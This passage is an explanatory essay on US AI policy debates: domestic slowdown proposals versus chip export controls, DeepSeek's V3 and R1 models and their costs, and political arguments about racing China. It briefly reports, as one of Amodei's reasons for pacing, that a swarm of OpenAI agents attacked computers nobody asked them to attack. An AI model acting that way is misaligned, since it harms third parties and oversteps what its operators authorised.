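# Restricting frontier AI at home and the race with foreign rivals: the DeepSeek episode and its aftermath

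## What is being restricted, and the terms of the dispute

A handful of American companies build the world's most capable AI models, and a group of Chinese companies follows some months behind. Models at or near the highest general capability so far are called frontier models. As these models have improved, some researchers, legislators and even heads of AI companies have asked for limits on how fast American developers may go. Opponents answer that such limits would bind only Americans. The dispute is therefore about whether Chinese developers would pass American developers if the Americans had to slow down.

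ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, describes a common intuition that if the United States slowed down, China would continue at roughly its old pace until it took the lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports President Trump's view that the United States cannot afford to lose its lead, because "whoever wins AI wins". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warning that a halt by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The argument gained much of its force in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model.

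The intuition may be right, but people who argue about it often conflate two kinds of policy, as well as two predictions, and this causes much of the disagreement.

### The companies and the regulator

Among American companies, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which brought this technology to the general public in late 2022. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for both slowing AI development at home and keeping advanced chips out of China. Google develops the Gemini models and designs some of its own AI chips.

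DeepSeek is a Chinese research company owned by High-Flyer, an algorithmic trading hedge fund. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. Its chief executive has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models.

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most of these developers want. Huawei is its largest Chinese competitor. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips American companies may sell to China and on what terms.

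### Limits on one's own developers and limits on what a rival can buy

A domestic restriction is a limit that a country or its firms place on their own frontier AI development, by law or by voluntary slowdown. Amodei's recent proposals are a good example. In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons: AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

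- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside the company
- speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement
- pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability to leave time for safety work. Amodei says it does not mean halting training or technical progress. So far this is only an outline for a law.

The items on that list would slow a developer by very different amounts. Risk assessments and audits may take little time, whereas a speed limit slows development by design. ChinaTalk also distinguishes limits on what developers may use (how much computing power, or how much AI for AI research) from rules that make them hold back a finished model for longer before release. A release delay makes everyone outside the company, including its Chinese competitors, wait longer to see the new model, but it is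 not pacing, because capabilities inside the company keep growing at the old rate.

The other kind of policy is export controls, US rules that forbid or license the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and memory to China. The Commerce Department has added to its chip rules several times since 2022, most recently in November 2026. Before that addition, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest chip importers as data centres there served Chinese customers.

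The new rule targets rented computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold is low, since developers train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

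Companies can also restrict sales voluntarily. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate for Anthropic, said that since September 2025 the company had barred users in China and majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world.

Domestic restrictions affect the leader's speed and export controls affect the follower's, so a person can consistently support one and oppose the other. DC Journal's op-ed *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race* asks Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years, on the grounds that over-regulation helps China, and to keep Nvidia's best chips away from China. Amodei wants both kinds of restriction. Trump opposes slowing down at home and keeps controls on the most advanced chips, but he has been open to selling China the less advanced H200, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports.

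Chinese state media tend to treat calls to slow AI development and chip controls as a single campaign. China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, described Amodei's call for pacing as a coordinated attempt "to blunt China's AI advance" and listed the chip controls alongside it.

### How developers make a frontier model

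A frontier model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers, called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them until the network produces useful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages.

In the first, pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network. With text, the network typically predicts what comes next, and the training process adjusts the weights slightly after each error. This takes weeks or months. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of information but is not yet much use as an assistant.

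In post-training, developers refine the base model. They may train it further on selected examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training procedure rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward depends on what people prefer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so the model can practise on a very large number of problems without a human marker. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through a problem in steps before they answer. Producing these steps takes additional processing power every time somebody uses the model.

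Both stages use compute, the processing power needed to build and run AI models. The amount depends on the number and quality of the chips and how long they run. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists compute as one of three sources of progress, along with better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips, and more or better training data. CSIS cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that computing resources were growing 4.6-fold a year and that better algorithms were worth another threefold, which multiply to about 13.8-fold.

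Because compute is growing 4.6-fold a year, a developer that gives up half of its compute falls back only to where it stood a little over five months earlier. This limits the damage that a cap on compute would do to an American developer. It also limits the damage that an export control can do to a Chinese one, unless the control keeps the shortage growing.

Governments that want to slow a rival restrict compute mainly because it is easier to control than ideas. Advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make, while ideas for better algorithms spread through papers and people. Chhabra, testifying for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, which is a reason to read its testimony with caution, but its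 emphasis on "controllable" seems right.

### Open weights and distillation

A developer can keep a trained model's weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with their best models. Or it can release an open-weight model, publishing the weights so that anyone can download and run it. DeepSeek has released its main models this way, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3 in 2026. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where the developer cannot see what they do. If an American law slowed American developers, the Chinese models that people had already downloaded would still be available.

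Closed weights do not fully protect a model from copying, because another developer can use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). The student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, which it can collect through ordinary paid access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art model.

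Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and nobody objects to that. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Distillation requires an existing model to learn from, so it helps a follower catch up but cannot directly produce a model better than the original.

Distillation is one form of spillover, which is any way that a leader's progress makes a follower's progress cheaper. ChinaTalk prefers "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind another. A Chinese developer can read about a technique that an American developer has already shown to work, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less. It can also hire people with relevant knowledge or steal information.

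The essay *America First* points out that some people who expect China to overtake a slower America also say that Chinese models owe their progress to copying American ones. These views are in tension, because if Chinese progress depends on spillover from American progress, slowing American models might also slow Chinese ones, even without a treaty.

### Overtaking and speeding up

One prediction in this debate, the overtaking claim, is that the rival passes you because you slowed down. The other, the speed-up claim, is that a restriction of either kind makes one or both sides go faster than they otherwise would.

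Whether Chinese developers overtake American ones depends on the size of the American lead, each side's speed, and how long the American slowdown lasts. To use invented numbers, suppose that Chinese developers trail by six months of the frontier's normal progress and that both sides have been moving at the same speed. American developers then slow to half speed.

| Chinese speed after the American slowdown | Time until Chinese developers draw level |
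|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 months |
| Three-quarters of the old speed, with less to copy | 24 months |
| Half the old speed | Never |

An American lead of G months lasts G / (c − a) months, where c and a are the new Chinese and American speeds as fractions of the old one. A slowdown that ends sooner uses up only part of the lead. If c is no greater than a, China never catches up.

"Overtake" here refers to the general capability of the best model, though a race could have other goals. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that Chinese policymakers, and most of the Chinese industry, care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical products.

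The speed-up claim is about how people respond to restrictions. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* notes that export controls give Chinese policymakers a reason to put more money into their own chip supply chain. If the US restricted its own developers, Chinese policymakers might see a chance to take the lead and spend more to do so. American developers, alarmed by the Chinese effort, could then speed up too.

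The overtaking claim and the speed-up claim can each be true without the other. In the first row of the table, Chinese developers overtake although nobody in China has done anything new, so only the overtaking claim is true. If Washington tightened its chip controls and Beijing responded by doubling its spending on chip factories, Chinese AI might advance faster than before but still more slowly than American AI. The speed-up claim would then be true, even though China would be falling further behind.

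"Speed up" is ambiguous, because a restriction can increase a rival's effort while reducing its progress. A large Chinese investment in chips is evidence of effort, but China could still end up with less compute than if it had been able to buy from Nvidia.

Roussel and colleagues give a more formal account in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, a frontrunner state and a laggard state each either race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would harm both. Each state's preference depends on the size of the gap between them, the winner's advantage, how harmful a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence at all.

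Two of the outcomes matter here, Subversion and Preemption. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the laggard races on because it sees a small chance to get ahead. The overtaking claim describes this situation. In Preemption, both race because each fears that the other will get there first, even though both may accept that the race will probably end badly. Preemption is most likely when the two are nearly level.

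The model is less help with the speed-up claim, because a state in it can only race or pause and so cannot respond to a restriction by racing harder. Preemption does show, though, that both sides can race flat out when neither has restricted anything. If China and the United States both speed up in the months after a new chip rule, the rule may have caused it, or they may already have been afraid of each other.

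## What DeepSeek released in early 2025 and what it cost

In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model that it compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 20 January 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, with test scores close to those of OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. DeepSeek published the weights of both models, along with papers on how it had made them.

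The V3 paper put the cost of training at about $5.6 million. Few people outside the industry noticed until R1 came out. Then, on Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, which took nearly $600 billion off the company's value. Investors apparently reasoned that developers would buy fewer chips if a good model needed so few.

The day before, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. On the day of the fall, President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. Within two weeks, members of Congress had proposed two bills, neither of which would have changed American safety rules. Senator Josh Hawley's bill would have cut American ties with Chinese AI, and a bill from two House members would have kept DeepSeek's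 app off government devices.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published that same week, Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling. He argued that when training becomes cheaper, developers spend the same money or more to get a better model. He also thought people had reacted to the wrong release, R1, because most of the new engineering was in V3. R1 may have attracted more attention partly because it showed users its reasoning, while o1 showed only the final answer.

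### How V3 saves computation and memory

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, large parts of the network are split into many smaller blocks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, or about one in eighteen.

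In each of these layers, a small component called a router scores 256 experts on how well they suit the token, activates the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. The amount of computation depends mainly on the parameters in use, so training V3 takes roughly as much computation per token as training an ordinary model of 37 billion parameters, although V3 can store far more knowledge. Anyone who runs V3 still needs enough storage to load all 671 billion parameters.

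A common problem in mixture-of-experts models is that the router keeps favouring the same few experts, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them stand idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias term that affects only which experts the router selects. After every training step, it lowered the term for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

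The basic idea behind V3's architecture was several years old. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces it through Google's GShard in 2020 and a paper that DeepSeek published in January 2024. DeepSeek took the idea further than most. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in late 2023, uses 13 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters per token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). That is 28%, compared with less than 6% for V3.

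V3 also needs less memory to run. A language model produces each new token by referring back to the earlier ones. For each earlier token it stores a key, which helps determine whether that token is relevant, and a value, which holds the information to take from it. Storing these avoids recalculating them each time, but the store, called the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory. V3 instead stores one much shorter list of numbers for each token, plus a small record of the token's position, and reconstructs the keys and values from that list when needed. DeepSeek had already used this method in V2, and it reports that the model performs about as well as it would with a full cache.

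The compressed cache mostly makes V3 cheaper to run. It probably helped with R1's training too, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate a huge number of long answers.

DeepSeek cut the cost of training V3 by doing most of the heavy multiplication with 8-bit instead of the usual 16-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. Shorter numbers mean larger rounding errors, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. DeepSeek's engineers also arranged for chips to exchange data while calculating, because otherwise V3's chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing. Amodei calls the engineering impressive but doubts that the chip controls were the main reason for it.

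### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI had shown with o1 in 2024 that reinforcement learning could make a model much better at mathematics and programming, but it had not published its method. DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper starts with R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained directly from V3's base model without first showing it worked examples of reasoning.

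DeepSeek gave R1-Zero questions whose answers a computer could check and asked it to write out its reasoning before answering. The training procedure rewarded correct answers and the right format, and ignored how the model had reached the answer. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the procedure compared each one with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

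Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the right ones more likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing about accuracy from that question. The questions therefore have to be hard enough that the model gets some answers wrong, but not so hard that it gets them all wrong.

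The usual alternative is to train a second model, about as large as the first, to predict the reward. Comparing answers within a group makes that model unnecessary, which saves memory and computation.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and went back over mistakes, although nobody had shown it how. But reinforcement learning probably strengthened habits of reasoning that its base model, V3, had already picked up. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's training data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

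R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model, trained it on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 more training examples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version published in *Nature* that September, describes the same procedure. The extra stages did little for mathematics, where R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, but far more for following instructions and writing answers that people like.

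The R1 paper gives these scores:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics, %) | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 65.0 | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (contest programming, rating) | 717 | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software, %) | 50.8 | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall, %) | 28.4 | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

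R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming but fell well short of it in factual recall. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but took o1's scores from OpenAI's published reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. On Chatbot Arena, an independent website where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January, after an adjustment for style.

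Amodei regards R1 as essentially a replication of o1. He argues that developers had only just begun to spend money on this kind of training, so anyone with a strong base model could make large gains cheaply, and that this would soon stop being true. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that he had left out R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered much more important than R1. The objection has some merit. One researcher told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models. DeepSeek had given all other developers, including American ones, a working method, even though it had not gone beyond o1.

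### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated its cost figure by multiplying the total hours its chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which the first American export controls, in 2022, still allowed to be sold to China. Washington banned those sales in October 2023.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
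| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **V3 and R1 together** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The supplement to a later version of the R1 paper, by Guo and colleagues, lists training costs for R1 that add up to $294,000. That total is very misleading when quoted alone, because nobody could have trained R1 for that amount without already having V3.

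DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and that each trillion took 180,000 chip-hours. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* multiplies these figures and gets the same 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training, or about $5.3 million.

That calculation relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the speed of its chips, which is plausible. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. Over 2.66 million chip-hours, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of an H800's theoretical maximum at 16-bit precision. A competent team could reach that speed even without the 8-bit arithmetic. The number of tokens is harder to confirm, as Amodei points out, because outsiders can count a published model's parameters but cannot see how much text its developer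 used.

Even at an assumed rent of $4 per GPU-hour, V3 would have cost about $11 million, which is cheap for a model of its quality.

A larger problem is that the figure leaves out many costs. The V3 report itself excludes earlier research and the trial runs in which DeepSeek tested its designs, training methods and data. Because the figure is a sum of chip rents, it also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. The R1 total similarly omits preparatory experiments on a smaller model. DeepSeek also used an early model from the R1 series as a teacher in V3's post-training, and the 5,000 hours for that stage can hardly cover the cost of making that model.

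The size of DeepSeek's chip fleet gives some idea of its other spending. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and the less powerful H20s. Amodei repeats this estimate but says that nobody can be certain it is true. He values such a fleet at around $1 billion and guesses that the major American AI companies had two or three times as many chips.

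If the estimate of 50,000 chips and the valuation are both about right, each chip cost roughly $20,000. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them, or 4% of the fleet. Those chips would have cost about $41 million to buy, seven times the published training cost. If DeepSeek could have used all 50,000 chips at the same efficiency, training V3 would have taken less than two and a half days.

Much of the astonishment in January 2025 came from comparing the cost of renting chips for one training run with an American company's total spending. Amodei rejects the idea that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. On that basis, V3 was perhaps five times cheaper to train than an older and somewhat better American model, rather than hundreds of times cheaper.

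### Whether V3 was ahead of the trend

Amodei argues that people should have expected a model five times cheaper, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability was already falling fast. The lower cost would still matter if nobody had expected it.

He estimates that costs fall by about a factor of four each year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should cost about a quarter as much a year later. V3 was not quite that good. He supposes that it was about 2x behind on the scaling curve, which relates spending on training to a model's capability. At equal efficiency, a developer would therefore need to spend twice as much to match the American models as to match V3. Multiplying the two factors, a model like V3 could cost eight times less than the American models and still be on trend.

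Several of these inputs are guesses. Amodei says he is guessing at the fourfold annual fall. A 2020 paper by his team suggested an annual gain of only 1.68-fold from better algorithms, though he thinks the rate has since sped up. He also assumes the twofold gap in quality, which he calls generous to DeepSeek. He presumably knows what Sonnet cost, but gives it only to the nearest order of magnitude. He allows a full year for costs to fall, although he says elsewhere in the essay that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older.

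Amodei also has an interest in whether DeepSeek's efficiency was unusual. His company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend export controls, which are easier to defend if that efficiency was ordinary.

Numbers from people who do not share that interest allow a partial check. Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year, a little below Amodei's fourfold. The table shows what different inputs imply. Its last column gives what Sonnet would have cost if V3 were exactly on trend. If Sonnet cost more than that, V3 beat the trend.

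| Annual fall in cost | Months allowed | Expected saving, with V3 2x weaker | Break-even cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x (Amodei's guess) | 12 | 8x | $45 million |
| 4x | 7 | 4.5x | $25 million |
| 3x (Epoch AI's estimate) | 12 | 6x | $33 million |
| 3x | 7 | 3.8x | $21 million |
| 1.68x (the 2020 figure) | 12 | 3.4x | $19 million |

If "a few $10M's" means that Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was slightly behind the trend on two of these rows and slightly ahead on the other three, by a factor of 1.6 at most. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was ahead on all five rows, by a factor of 1.1 to 2.7.

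Amodei is probably right that V3 was not a break with the past, but his stronger claim, that it was "on-trend at best", depends on his choosing the inputs most favourable to it. A saving of two or three times beyond the trend would have been a real achievement, though it would not have changed the economics of the industry. Only Anthropic can say whether it happened, since it has not published what Sonnet cost. Amodei does concede that a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost.

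### What the episode can test

Opponents of regulation cite DeepSeek's release, yet no binding American limit on frontier training was in force when DeepSeek was catching up.

No law had held American developers back, so that can't explain how DeepSeek got so close to them. California came closest to having such a law. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to notify the government of their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. It did not limit the size or speed of those runs, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Companies' own safety policies were voluntary.

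Even an American company could have trained V3 without coming under SB 1047 or having to report the run under the executive order. Both set their threshold for new models at 10²⁶ operations, and V3 took about a thirtieth of that. SB 1047 also required a training cost of more than $100 million.

V3 and R1 are evidence that the American lead was small, probably under a year. That helps the opponents of restriction, because a small lead leaves little room to slow down. But DeepSeek made its 2024 progress while American developers were going at full speed and producing new models and ideas for others to learn from. The episode therefore doesn't show how fast Chinese developers would go if the Americans slowed down, and the claim that they would overtake the Americans depends on that speed.

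Export controls were the restriction in force, so the episode is better evidence about them than about domestic restrictions. The evidence is still limited, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's best chips.

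## The case that restriction at home hands the lead to China

Opponents of domestic restrictions draw a simple lesson from DeepSeek: if a Chinese company can keep up with fast American competitors, it would overtake slow ones. Their argument has four premises:

1. The American lead is short.
2. China will not stop if the United States does.
3. American rules slow only the developers who have to obey them.
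4. Coming second would be dangerous, and perhaps irreversible.

If all four are true, the United States should not restrict its own frontier developers, at least not alone. The argument depends on all four. A country with a five-year lead could slow down for a year and still be ahead, and a country that would be fine in second place has much less reason to fear losing the lead.

### The support for each premise

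David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former White House "AI czar", made the best-known statement of the first premise. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said in June 2026, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. "So really, every month counts." People who disagree with him about policy accept roughly the same number. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, puts the lead at about six and a half months in a podcast episode sympathetic to slowing down.

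In September 2026 Trump said that "we're leading by a lot", according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). If he is right, the first premise is false and the United States has some room to slow down.

On the second premise, the policy researcher Dean Ball gives a good reason to think China could keep going. OpenAI kept its method for training o1 secret, yet DeepSeek found a similar one within months. *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (Ball, 2025) concludes that American policy can reduce China's computing power but "cannot weaken the minds of China's finest researchers". Whether China would want to keep going is a separate question, but even Amodei worries that it might. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest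 dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

Sacks took this premise further in May 2026. He said that "the real issue is not what the American labs do", because Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months anyway, as Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* reports. On this view, the United States would lose its lead by restraining its own labs, and the dangerous capability would still emerge.

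The third premise is almost true by definition, since California cannot regulate a company in Hangzhou. It is harder to show that a given rule would slow anyone down much. Sacks's example is an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. With a lead of six to nine months, a six-month approval process would be serious if developers had to stop work while they waited, but much less serious if it delayed only the release.

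Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Amodei wants developers to be able to withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which is impossible once they have published the weights. Leavy argues that such rules would leave the open-weight market to China, whose Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months.

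Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported the fourth premise in dramatic terms in September 2026. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He added that America's large defence budget would not protect the country if China pulled away in AI. 80,000 Hours sets out a more sober version, that an authoritarian government could end up with the most powerful technology in history, but disputes the conclusion drawn from it.

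Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher whom Qi interviewed, replies that Americans always expect others to treat them as they would treat others. He may be right about how Americans think, but the premise holds even if China has no plan for domination, because it requires only that a much stronger rival could do serious harm and that nobody could be sure it would not.

### The argument in American politics

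In a letter opposing California's SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) said it supported federal regulation that "ensures that the U.S. maintains its lead in AI development". Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that the letter argued only a clear federal framework would preserve the American advantage over rivals such as China. The letter also warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. That would hurt California, but the US would keep those who moved to another state.

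Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of its provisions. The other opponents included Google, Mozilla and eight Democrats from California's congressional delegation, according to Roll Call (2024), so the opposition was not limited to China hawks. Governor Newsom's stated reason for his veto, which had little to do with China, was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public a false sense of security.

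After R1 came out, Ball cited it in arguing against state AI laws. He expected state legislatures to consider as many as a thousand AI bills in 2025, and he feared that a "patchwork" of them would eventually make talk of American decline more realistic. The bills that worried him most dealt with discrimination by automated systems. They would have created paperwork for developers and for businesses that use AI, but would not have limited how capable a model could be. Ball also rejected the popular conclusion that R1 had proved export controls useless.

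Two weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". His main target was European regulation of American companies. But in a *New York Times* interview that May, when asked about a pause, he said he did not know, because China might not pause as well and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

That same month, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, presented the measure as a way to beat China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025, which suggests that the argument had persuaded few senators to override the states. Three weeks later the White House published its AI strategy, "Winning the Race", which told federal agencies to consider a state's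 AI rules when awarding AI funding.

These fights were largely about whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI. OpenAI asked for federal rules and Sacks for "one rulebook", and a single national law would satisfy both while still restricting developers.

According to NDTV, Sacks said Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 showed that the United States could not risk slowing down through excessive regulation. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus agreed that China was closing the gap but said American regulation was not the cause. That is a good reply to anyone who blames regulation for the shrinking lead, but it doesn't address the claim that a smaller lead makes future regulation riskier.

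Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026 shifted the argument to frontier development itself. The next day, Trump told reporters in Ireland that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that winning would help deal with the risks (Republic World, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said on CNN that China "will overlap us" if the government regulated AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Bessent gave his warning about "no day after tomorrow" a few days before Amodei's essay, and seems to have aimed it at people who did not want data centres near their homes.

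Johnson and Sacks both accepted that companies could choose to slow down, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that restriction hands China the lead. Johnson told reporters that a moratorium would give China the edge, but also said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should," according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Sacks wrote he would support a company's decision to slow down if its unreleased models were frightening enough, but told such a company to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

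A company that slows down voluntarily loses as much ground to China as one that slows down by law, so if Johnson and Sacks are sincere, they must object partly to compulsion itself. Sacks suspects "regulatory capture", in which established companies obtain rules that hold back newer competitors. This concern is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on competition with China. Perhaps Johnson and Sacks also expect that only one or two companies would slow down voluntarily, and that the others would preserve the national lead.

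Trump took the same position at the end of the month. He promised never to "stifle" AI, then signed a voluntary accord with the companies and praised their "tremendous self-policing", according to AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

80,000 Hours questions the motives of some people who make this argument. It notes that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in the White House, and cites a *New York Times* finding that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies at the time. Sacks says that ethics officials approved his position. Financial interests do not make the four premises false, and Amodei has them too. But anyone who believes that every month matters in the race with China needs a good explanation for wanting to sell it chips.

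### The game behind the argument

The argument resembles a standard problem in game theory. Suppose the United States and China each choose either to restrain their AI developers or to race. Each cell of the table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for now.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
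| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

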